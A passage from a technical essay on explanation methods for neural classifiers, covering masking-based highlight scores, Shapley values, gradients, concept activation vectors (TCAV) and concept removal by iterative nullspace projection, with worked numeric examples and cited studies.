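Suppose the classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.35 without the highlight and 0.85 on the highlight alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a low score means that the words suffice. If a method scores every word instead of choosing a set, DeYoung and colleagues compute both measures for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens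 and average each one.

LIME, one of the methods they tested this way, masks many random subsets of the words, runs the classifier on each masked version and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which words are present. Each word's coefficient is its score. The table gives the results for film reviews and a measure of how well the scores agree with evidence marked by people, where higher is better.

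| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

Attention agreed best with people's judgments, but masking the words that LIME chose changed the prediction more. LIME has an advantage in this test because it also works by masking words, and any problems with masking affect both LIME's scores and the test's.

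### When the masked text is strange

A review with half its words missing is very unlike the training data, so a fall in the probability may come from the oddity of the text rather than the loss of those particular words. The oddity can also hide the effect of removing important words, because neural classifiers are often very confident about nonsense.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, exposed the second error by repeatedly deleting the *least* important word as long as the prediction stayed the same. The words that remain should be the ones that matter. The researchers shortened only the hypothesis in SNLI and only the question in SQuAD (questions about a paragraph) and VQA (questions about an image). On average, 1.5 words of the hypothesis and 2.3 words of the question remained. When the question "What did Tesla spend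 Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

People's score on SQuAD fell from 80.6 with the original questions to 31.7 with the shortened ones, and their accuracy on the SNLI pairs labelled entailment fell from 76.4% to 27.7%. When they had to choose between a shortened text and one with the same number of randomly chosen words, they split almost evenly on most tasks.

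Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since the models were never trained to be unsure about fragments. That probably explains much of the effect, but one of their results complicates this explanation. A second SNLI model with a different architecture gave the same prediction for 81.3% of the shortened hypotheses it received. This figure should be lower if the leftover words mattered only because of quirks in one network. Some of them may be real statistical clues in SNLI, where the label is known to be predictable from the hypothesis alone. In that case masking has correctly found what the model uses, and people's confusion shows only that they would use something else.

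The clearest numbers for the first error, where the drop occurs because the altered input is unfamiliar, come from images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained a standard image network on ImageNet to 76.68% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced by the average colour, but new networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the label was still in the remaining tenth of the pixels, and the original network could not use it because it had not been trained on such images.

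### Retraining, and training with masks

Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". An explanation method first ranks the pixels of every training and test image. ROAR then replaces the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour and trains new networks on the altered images. If the ranking was good, accuracy should fall sharply. By this standard, three common gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking.

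Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the network being tested is then no longer the one that made the decision. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds, that is weaker evidence that the original network did not use them. Their demonstration on artificial data has 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label, and they remove the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy falls quickly, and with retraining it holds until those 12 are gone. They conclude that the test without retraining is misleading. However, by their formula all 16 features share a source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 features to subtract that noise from the other four. The original model therefore does depend on the 12, as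 masking without retraining shows, even though retraining shows that the remaining data still contain the information needed to predict the label.

The retrained network may also learn from clues created by the removal. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels are such a clue, much as the comma was for Lei and colleagues' encoder. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test is persistently biased in a way related to how blurry an explanation is. This bias may affect the results for Hooker and colleagues' two best-performing methods, which average over noisy copies of an image and tend to remove whole objects. Neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, so a method that removes scattered pixels leaves most of that information behind, however well it identifies the important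 ones.

Hase and colleagues reject the original form of the objection. They argue that the cause of a drop is clear for one trained network, because only the input changed. They worry instead about where the network's response to the changed input came from. They imagine a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word always leaves a lone mask token, which never occurred in the classifier's training. The output for that input depends mostly on the network's initial weights and settings, so every explanation compares a learned response with an arbitrary one. People expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from the data.

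Their remedy is to train the classifier on masked texts too. For every text in a batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. For BERT on SNLI, it raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between the stand-ins. After this training, a mask token means roughly "some unknown word", because the classifier has learned how often each label goes with the words that remain.

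The size of the improvement also suggests that general pretraining does not prepare a classifier for heavily masked text, even though the mask token was among the best of the five stand-ins.

Feng and colleagues also retrain the model, but they fine-tune it to be as uncertain as possible about the shortened texts. Accuracy on normal texts barely changed, shortened SQuAD questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's score on them rose from 31.7 to 51.6. If "dancing" is all that is left of a hypothesis labelled contradiction, Hase and colleagues train the classifier to predict contradiction as often as the data warrant, while Feng and colleagues train it to favour no label. Hase and colleagues' method seems right for measuring evidence, because a single remaining word can still be weak evidence for a label.

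Either way, the result is a new classifier. If its owner puts it into use, explanations of its decisions concern the classifier people deal with, which ROAR can't offer. If an older classifier has already made the decision, mask training comes too late. Training with random masks also doesn't fully prepare a classifier for the texts an explanation method produces. The method selects which words to mask based on the prediction, so its texts differ systematically from randomly masked ones.

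### Two words that each suffice

Suppose a review contains "superb" and "delightful", and the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 if either word is present and 0.2 if neither is. Masking one of them changes nothing, as with "She" and "Ms." in the paralegal's biography, but masking both lowers the probability by 0.7. A list of single-word effects would therefore give zero to the only two words that mattered, and a better mask token would not change this.

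The highlight scores detect half of the problem. "Superb" alone has a sufficiency of 0, which is perfect, and a comprehensiveness of 0, which is as bad as an irrelevant word's. The pair has a comprehensiveness of 0.7.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, try to divide the credit fairly. One starts with every word masked and restores them one at a time in random order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the probability at the moment it returns. If v(S) is the probability when only the words in S are present, and n is the number of words, then

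φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets that do not contain i. In the review there are two possible orders. If "superb" returns first, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 and "delightful" then adds nothing. If "delightful" returns first, it gets the whole 0.7. Each word therefore receives 0.35, and the two values add up to the effect of masking both.

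This is better than two zeros, but no intervention on the review, such as masking one of the words, lowers the probability by 0.35. The same numbers can also describe a very different classifier, one that assigns "positive" a probability of 0.9 only if *both* words are present, and 0.2 otherwise.

| | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of masking "superb" | 0 | 0.7 |
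| Effect of masking "delightful" | 0 | 0.7 |
| Effect of masking both | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Interaction | −0.7 | +0.7 |

The Shapley values are identical in the two cases, but changing the decision requires removing both words in one case and only one in the other. The interaction in the last row distinguishes the cases. It is v(both) − v("superb" only) − v("delightful" only) + v(neither), which is negative when the words duplicate each other and positive when both are needed.

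For this reason the candidate factor space has to include sets of words, which makes it very large. A review of 145 words, the average length in the beer data, has 10,440 pairs and 497,640 triples. Exact Shapley values need the classifier's output for every subset of words, so in practice researchers use approximations such as KernelSHAP, as *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes. These approximations need less computation but still return one number per word.

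### Gradients

A gradient is much cheaper. The network represents each word by a vector of numbers, its embedding, and one forward and one backward pass give the slope of the output with respect to every number in every embedding. *Gradient saliency* treats a word as important if small changes to its embedding v would change the probability quickly. A common variant, *gradient times input*, multiplies the two:

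score(i) = v_i · ∂p/∂v_i

The multiplication makes this score an estimate of the effect of replacing the word's embedding with zeros. The estimate would be exact if the output were a linear function of the embedding. Like masking with a zero vector, the score relies on an odd stand-in for the word. Feng and colleagues used it to choose which words to delete and report that it picked the same words as masking each one.

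The estimate can still be badly wrong about the size of the effect, because a classifier's output is rarely linear in its input. Suppose the embedding is a single number v, equal to 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is gone, and the probability of the class is 1/(1 + e^(−5v)). Removing the word lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.5, an effect of 0.493. But the slope at v = 1 is only 0.033, so gradient times input gives 0.033. The probability is already so close to 1 that weakening the word slightly barely changes it, even though removing the word changes it a lot. An infinitesimal change also has no clear meaning for text, since no word lies a thousandth of the way from "superb" to nothing.

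*Integrated gradients* deals with the flat part of the curve by adding up the slopes along the whole path from a baseline, such as the zero vector, to the actual embedding. In the example this gives 0.493. In general the scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline, a property called *completeness*. Shapley-based methods such as SHAP have it too.

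Completeness sounds reassuring, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that it comes at a cost. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and also *linear*, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get by itself. Suppose a user wants to know from such a score whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly. For any test the user could base on the score,

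specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the test's worst-case rate of answering correctly when the output falls, and specificity is its worst-case rate when the output rises. A coin flip reaches the bound, so no test is guaranteed to do better than chance.

The single-number example shows why. Completeness fixes the score at p(1) − p(0) = 0.493 whatever the curve does in between, so the score is the same whether the curve is rising, flat or falling as it reaches v = 1. The proof builds such curves from straight pieces, which neural networks can easily represent. The plain gradient gives the correct answer to this question as long as the change is small enough.

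The theorem concerns the worst case over a large class of models, and attribution methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing at predicting which way to move a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods such as the gradient could do better on simple tables, but did no better than guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it.

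The theorem matters less for words than it may seem. It assumes features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, but a word that is either present or masked has only two. With one such word, a complete score equals the effect of masking it. With several words, the scores add up to the correct total, but the problem is how the method divides that total among them, as the two values of 0.35 showed.

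### Looking for groups of words

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues assume models with many pieces. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features.

LIME's linear formula illustrates the difference. Let a and b be 1 when "superb" and "delightful" are present and 0 when they are masked. The best linear fit to the four possible texts, counting each equally, is 0.375 + 0.35a + 0.35b. For the full review it predicts a probability of 1.075, which is impossible. With a term for the pair, the fit is exact:

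p = 0.2 + 0.7a + 0.7b − 0.7ab

The last coefficient is the interaction from the table. For the 145-word review, the formula would need 10,440 such terms, one for each pair of words, and many more if three or four words can act together. Finding interactions in long texts is only practical if nearly all of these coefficients are close to zero and the program can find the rest without measuring every coefficient. Negation and fixed phrases make that plausible for many reviews. It is less plausible for a text that repeats its message throughout, because any one of twenty words may be enough to produce the classifier's decision.

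Second derivatives can hint at interactions between features with less computation. Integrated Hessians, one of the interaction methods that Zhang and colleagues list, extends integrated gradients by measuring how the slope for one feature changes as another feature changes. Like integrated gradients, it evaluates the classifier at inputs that don't correspond to any text.

A third approach is to search directly for a set of words with a good score. Hase and colleagues' *parallel local search* starts from ten random highlights, makes changes to each and keeps only those that improve sufficiency or comprehensiveness. With a budget of about 1,000 passes through the network per text, it was the only method they tested that consistently beat random search, which picks the best of many random highlights. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, its highlights for ordinarily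 trained classifiers scored 72.8 points on comprehensiveness, compared with 55.8 for random search and 52.0 for LIME.

Such a search can find "superb" and "delightful" together because it scores them as a set. But if a highlight starts with neither word, adding just one doesn't improve the score, so the search may discard that addition and miss the pair. Starting from several highlights reduces this risk.

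Searching also makes the problem of strange inputs worse, because a program that tries hundreds of fragments will find any that the classifier overreacts to. On SNLI, random search found highlights that made ordinarily trained classifiers slightly *more* confident than the full text did, with an average sufficiency of −1.5 points. For classifiers trained on masked texts, average sufficiency was 15.4 points. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend their search only for classifiers trained this way, even though the scores look worse.

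## Concept activation vectors: measuring sensitivity to a concept

A search for groups of words takes many runs because the program starts without information about which words belong together. People can often supply that information. For example, someone who suspects that a classifier of biographies uses gender can collect biographies of women without listing every word that marks them as women. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) turn such a collection into a measurement called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). They developed it on image classifiers, and the usual example is testing whether stripes affect a network's recognition of zebras.

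### From a set of examples to a direction

The analyst collects some inputs that show the concept and some random inputs. These need not come from the training data, and for one class Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from an image search. A program runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the *concept activation vector* v is the unit vector normal (perpendicular) to it that points towards the concept examples.

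Let a be the layer's activations for an input x, and let g_k(a) be the logit that the rest of the network computes from them for class k. The sensitivity of class k to the concept is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [g_k(a + εv) − g_k(a)] / ε = ∇g_k(a) · v

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −1), then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Moving the activations by 0.01 along v would raise the logit by about 0.004.

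S describes one input. To describe a class, Kim and colleagues count:

TCAV score = (inputs of class k with S > 0) / (all inputs of class k)

A score near 1 means that a small push towards the concept raises the logit for almost every input of the class. But the count uses only the sign of S, so very different classifiers can get the same score. With ten inputs:

| Sensitivities | TCAV score | Average sensitivity |
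|---|---|---|
| Eight of +2, two of −2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Eight of +0.001, two of −0.001 | 0.8 | 0.0006 |
| Eight of +0.001, two of −5 | 0.8 | −1.0 |

In the second row the concept hardly matters, and in the third it counts against the class on average. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't show that a concept is "very important", because the formula leaves out the size of the sensitivities. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could take size into account.

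The score can be even cruder at some layers. In a classifier whose logits are Wh, the gradient of a class's logit with respect to h is that class's row of W for every input. Every biography therefore has the same sensitivity, so the score at this layer can only be 0 or 1.

### Testing the score against chance

Any two sets of pictures will produce a vector, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with the same concept examples and new random ones each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold because they test two hypotheses. In one layer of an image network, dots scored high for zebras, but they discarded that result because it failed the test.

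With so many runs, the test can detect very small differences. If the 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the t-statistic is about 4.5, which is highly significant even though a score of 0.52 is close to no effect. The test also can't detect a flaw in the concept examples. If all the pictures of stripes also show animals, all 500 vectors will point partly towards animals, and the scores will still be very consistent.

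More random examples don't necessarily make the TCAV score stable. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove that the variance of the vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. But in most of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score levelled off, because some inputs have sensitivities so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector flips the sign of the sensitivity. Their experiments included a BERT classifier of film reviews, with concepts defined by lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. They recommend averaging the scores from several vectors, each based on a modest number of examples.

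Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, recommend the opposite, a single vector trained on all the examples. They also replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. In one version, each input contributes Φ(S/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is the standard deviation of S due to the random choice of examples. An input with S/τ = 0.1 contributes 0.54 instead of 1, and one with S/τ = 3 contributes 0.999. This should help with the sign flips. However, the score doesn't measure the size of the effect, because τ shrinks as examples accumulate, and eventually even a sensitivity of 0.001 contributes almost 1.

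### Captions and eye scans

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against a known answer by making a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each picture. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. At a noise level of 30%, each correct caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word such as "rabbit". A network could learn to classify the pictures by the object, the caption or both.

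The researchers then removed the captions and measured accuracy. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network had relied on the picture. By this standard, all four networks used the picture more than the caption for cabs, while for cucumbers their reliance on the picture rose with the noise level. The TCAV score for the picture concept followed the same pattern, staying high for cabs in all four networks and rising with the noise level for cucumbers.

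Kim and colleagues rightly call this ground truth approximate. Accuracy without captions shows whether the network can classify from the picture alone. A network that can classify from either the picture or the caption would also be accurate on this test, even if it uses both when both are present.

They also asked 50 people to judge the same question from saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its importance. Each person saw maps from one network, trained with either no noise or 100% noise, and rated how important the picture and the caption were. Participants identified the more important concept 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. They did not see TCAV scores, so the experiment is more evidence against saliency maps than evidence that people understand TCAV. Still, two numbers, one for the picture and one for the caption,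 are much harder to misread than a saliency map.

In the medical case, a network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the features that doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For grade 1, aneurysms scored relatively high, although doctors associate them with a higher grade. The network often graded mild cases as 2, and the doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the network to give aneurysms less weight at grade 1. The weight given to aneurysms plausibly explains these errors, and the method is meant to find errors that a doctor can describe in her own terms. But the researchers did not test whether reducing the network's response to aneurysms improved its grades.

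### What a tiny push can establish

The method changes the activations of one layer along the concept activation vector v and leaves the input and the weights unchanged.

TCAV moves a layer's activations from a to a + εv, with ε shrinking to zero, so it never removes or replaces the concept. Suppose the zebra logit contains the term 3·min(s, 1), where s is the amount of striping the layer represents, and s is about 2 for every zebra. Removing the stripes would lower the logit by 3, but adding slightly more striping changes nothing, so the sensitivity S is 0 for every zebra and the TCAV score is also 0. As Schnoor and colleagues note, zero and negative sensitivities count the same. A concept on which the class depends completely could therefore get the same score as one that counts against the class.

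In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) object to this reliance on slopes and add that the score can't distinguish between two kinds of dependence. If a network labels people in photographs by profession, a high score for lab coats doesn't show whether it calls everyone in a lab coat a doctor or calls only people in lab coats doctors.

The score also doesn't compare the class with an alternative, or foil. If a push towards "female" raises the paralegal logit by 0.2 and the attorney logit by 0.5, the biography counts as a positive case for paralegal, although the push made attorney more likely relative to paralegal. The derivative of the paralegal logit minus the attorney logit would be −0.3, which would show that the push favours attorney over paralegal.

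*What else changes?* Everything else that v happens to encode changes too, and this is where most of the later criticism lies.

The behaviour TCAV measures is better evidence about the original model than behaviour under masking, because TCAV uses the trained weights and its infinitesimal step stays very close to the activations of a real input. The direction of the step can still be artificial, since real inputs may never differ from one another along v.

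### When the direction is not the concept

A linear classifier is trained to separate two sets, and the direction that separates them best may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is the concept plus background noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The classifier separates the sets best by subtracting the second activation from the first, which cancels the noise, so v is (1, −1)/√2. But adding the concept to an input changes only the first activation. If the class's logit is minus the second activation, the concept has no effect on the logit. Yet S is about 0.71 for every input, so the TCAV score is 1, the maximum.

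*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) calls such unrelated signals distractors and proposes "pattern-based" vectors that leave them out. A simple vector of this kind is the average activation of the concept examples minus that of the other examples. In the example, the noise averages out, so the vector is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is correctly 0.

Averaging removes noise but leaves correlations between the concept and other attributes. Most paralegals in BIOS are women, so the average woman's biography differs from the average man's in profession as well as gender. A vector built from that difference points partly towards "paralegal", and the paralegal logit may well respond to it. For this reason, the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises taking all the examples from one class. For gender, that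 could mean comparing female surgeons with male surgeons.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) studies correlations between concepts using a dataset of coloured, textured shapes. The researchers trained one network on images in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and another on images in which triangles were the only red shapes. Both had to recognise striped triangles, among other classes. Only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers of the first network, but red did too in the second. The second network recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so the researchers think it unlikely that it used colour. They attribute red's high score to the overlap between the vectors for red and triangles.

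That may be right, but perfect accuracy on striped triangles doesn't prove it. In the second dataset every red shape is a triangle, so a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle would make no mistakes on these images. Showing the network a red striped square would be a better test.

High accuracy in detecting the concept doesn't guarantee a good vector either. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained an ordinary concept classifier for each of 148 objects, such as horses and cars, on the activations of an image network. They then trained a second classifier for each object, using as positive examples only images without the object that the first had misclassified as containing it. The second classifiers still detected the objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing.

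The two vectors for the same object were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Part of this similarity comes from the design, because the second classifier was trained on the first one's mistakes. The 74% is stronger evidence, and it means that much of what looks like detecting a horse can be done from other things that tend to appear in pictures with horses, or from features that horses share with other things.

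### Other examples, other layers

If v captured a concept in general, a different set of examples should give nearly the same vector. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this on a scene classifier in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They computed vectors for 32 concepts from each of two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Each vector detected its concept well within its own collection, but the average cosine between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08, where 0 would mean perpendicular. One likely reason is that the same objects appear alongside different objects and in different proportions in the two collections. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Two nearly perpendicular vectors could still give S the same sign for most inputs, so the cosine alone doesn't show how far the TCAV scores would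 differ.

The choice of negative examples also matters. Nicolson and colleagues tried to find medical concepts in a network that detects melanoma. Their concept classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate with random images as the negative set, and 60 to 75% accurate with images that doctors had marked as lacking the feature. A ruler in the image was much easier to detect than any medical concept. The effect of the negative set may be why Kim and colleagues often compared concepts directly, for example by training a classifier to separate stripes from dots and mesh instead of from random pictures. In Woodward's terms, such a comparison makes the second value explicit.

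Layers can disagree too. In Nicolson and colleagues' network for coloured shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although classifiers could detect shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. To see how common this is, they computed a consistency score:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the random baseline − 0.5)|

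The baseline is the average score of vectors trained on random images. Consistency is 1 if the scores for all layers fall on the same side of the baseline and 0 if they split evenly, so a split of three to one gives 0.5. Average consistency was 0.84 for the shapes and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet, but 23% and 14% of the combinations of concept and class, respectively, scored 0.5 or less. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. If so, both scores may be correct, but neither is enough to tell whether the network uses crosses in general. An analyst who reports only one layer could unintentionally pick the one that confirms a suspicion.

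These studies all concern images. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) applied TCAV to a RoBERTa classifier of toxic language and compared several kinds of sentiment with two control concepts. Such controls seem especially useful for text, where positive and negative words differ in topic, formality and frequency as well as sentiment.

### Concepts that nobody named

TCAV can only test a concept that someone has thought of. Automatic methods instead search the activations for recurring directions. ACE, an early method, cut images into segments, grouped the segments with similar activations and treated each group as a concept. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) object that ACE could assign a segment to only one group and that it created artefacts by filling in the area around each segment.

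Their own method starts with all the images that the network assigned to a class, including its mistakes. It takes crops of these images and stores their activations as the rows of a matrix A. It then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative entries in U or W

Each column of W is a direction, and each row of U gives the amount of each direction in one crop. For example, if the directions are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), a crop with activations (4, 3, 2) consists of 2 units of the first and 3 of the second. Because no entry of U or W can be negative, directions can't cancel each other, which tends to produce recognisable parts. A person names each direction after looking at the crops that contain the most of it. For chain saws, the directions seemed to stand for the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. If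 a direction looks like a mixture, the method takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer.

Fel and colleagues rank the concepts by varying their amounts and computing Sobol indices, which measure how much of the resulting variation in the output involves each concept. They don't use derivatives because gradients in large networks are noisy. Their changes are larger than TCAV's, so this ranking could detect the stripes that TCAV missed in the min(s, 1) example. In one case, the network had labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, and people who shovel snow often wear ski pants.

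The names remain guesses, but one can test whether the crops contain what the network responds to. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) extracted four concepts for each ImageNet class with a related method. For each concept, they picked one crop that the network did not assign to the class, then stacked the four crops into one image. The network assigned the stacked image to the intended class for 911 of the 1,000 classes. It labelled the separate basketball crops jack-o'-lantern, volleyball, volleyball and horizontal bar, but labelled the stack basketball with a confidence of 0.96. With only two of the crops, a numbered jersey and feet on a hall floor, the confidence was still 0.87. This shows that the fragments are jointly sufficient in a rather strange image, but not that the network needs them in an ordinary photograph of a basketball game.

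*Sparse autoencoders* look for many more directions. They are motivated by the idea that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons, because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. The autoencoder is a small extra network that turns a representation h into a long list of numbers z and then reconstructs h from it:

z = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + c, loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

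ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the last term penalises every active unit. Training therefore favours reconstructions that use only a few of the thousands of units. Each column of D is a candidate concept. A person or a language model names it by reading the texts that most activate its unit.

Recent tests of sparse autoencoders on language models have been disappointing. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders were not competitive with simpler methods at detecting concepts, and that the difference between average activations was among the best methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether the autoencoders' units help when labels are scarce or noisy, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary classifiers trained on the activations. Both tests used concepts with labelled examples,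 so they are a reason to prefer the simpler vectors when someone can name the concept. They are weaker evidence on whether sparse autoencoders can find a concept that nobody had thought to look for.

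## Removing a concept from the representation

An analyst can use a concept activation vector to change the activations slightly, or can delete the concept from the representation h entirely and check whether the classifier still chooses the same label. Deleting the concept, called an amnesic intervention, can detect a dependence that a small change misses, such as the zebra classifier's dependence on stripes.

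### Projecting out a direction

Suppose the representation of a biography is h = (2, 1) and the first number encodes gender, so the concept direction is u = (1, 0). For a choice between paralegal and attorney, only the difference between their two rows of W matters. If that difference is w = (1, 1), paralegal leads by w · h = 3, which gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. A projection subtracts the part of h that lies along u:

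h′ = h − (h · u)u = (2, 1) − 2(1, 0) = (0, 1)

The lead falls to 1 and the probability to about 0.73. By this test, gender accounted for two of the three points.

Now let w be (0, 1). The lead is 1 both before and after the projection, although h contained gender as clearly as in the previous case. Training a classifier to detect a concept in h, known as *probing*, therefore shows only that the representation contains the concept. Whether the decision uses it depends on what the rest of the network does with h.

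In a real network, several directions usually carry information about gender. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) deal with this by repeating the projection, a method they call iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representations.
2. Project every representation onto the classifier's *nullspace*, the set of vectors that its weights turn into zero.
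3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value.

The first test was on word embeddings. Before any removal, a linear classifier could tell words with male associations from words with female ones with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of removal and to 49.3% after 35. Removing ten directions that people had picked by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced it only to 80.7%, so the embeddings evidently contain many gender cues that people would not think to list.

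Ravfogel and colleagues also applied 300 rounds of projection to BERT's representations of the BIOS biographies. Accuracy at predicting the profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the typical gap between men and women in the share of correct predictions for a profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095. They wanted a fairer classifier, so they trained a new last layer on the projected vectors. Explaining a decision of the original classifier requires keeping the old last layer, because a new one may rely on something else.

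### Which properties BERT uses to predict words

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a method of the same name that keeps the old layer. They studied BERT's original task of predicting words, a classification with one class for every token in the vocabulary. They used INLP to remove six grammatical properties from the last representation, one at a time.

Any damage to h can lower accuracy, so the study includes two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. The other gives BERT the correct value of the deleted property as an extra input and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property probably caused the drop. For the results in the table, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

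| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Without random directions | With the property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (subject, object) | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
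| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

A probe can detect the start and end of phrases well, but removing this information from the representation doesn't hurt BERT's predictions. This is an example of the w = (0, 1) case in a real network. There is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech, because removing it hurt the predictions much more than removing random directions did.

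Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but their control gives little support for this. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing as many random directions was nearly as destructive. When they hid the word to be predicted, both kinds of removal reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 4.7%.

The effect also varied by type of word. With the word hidden, removing the coarse part of speech lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. This difference makes sense because part of speech narrows the candidates to a handful for a determiner but to thousands for a noun. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

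Jacovi and colleagues, who remove gender from h in this way, do the same with word overlap in inference pairs.

### When the projection removes too much

INLP relies on its classifiers to find the concept, so distractors (unrelated signals) can mislead it, as they can mislead concept activation vectors. Suppose again that the first activation is the concept plus unrelated content t and the second is t alone, so the classifier learns the direction (1, −1)/√2. If gender is 2 for women and −2 for men, and t = 1, a woman's biography has activations (3, 1) and a man's has (−1, 1). The table compares INLP with two gentler methods.

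| | Woman | Man |
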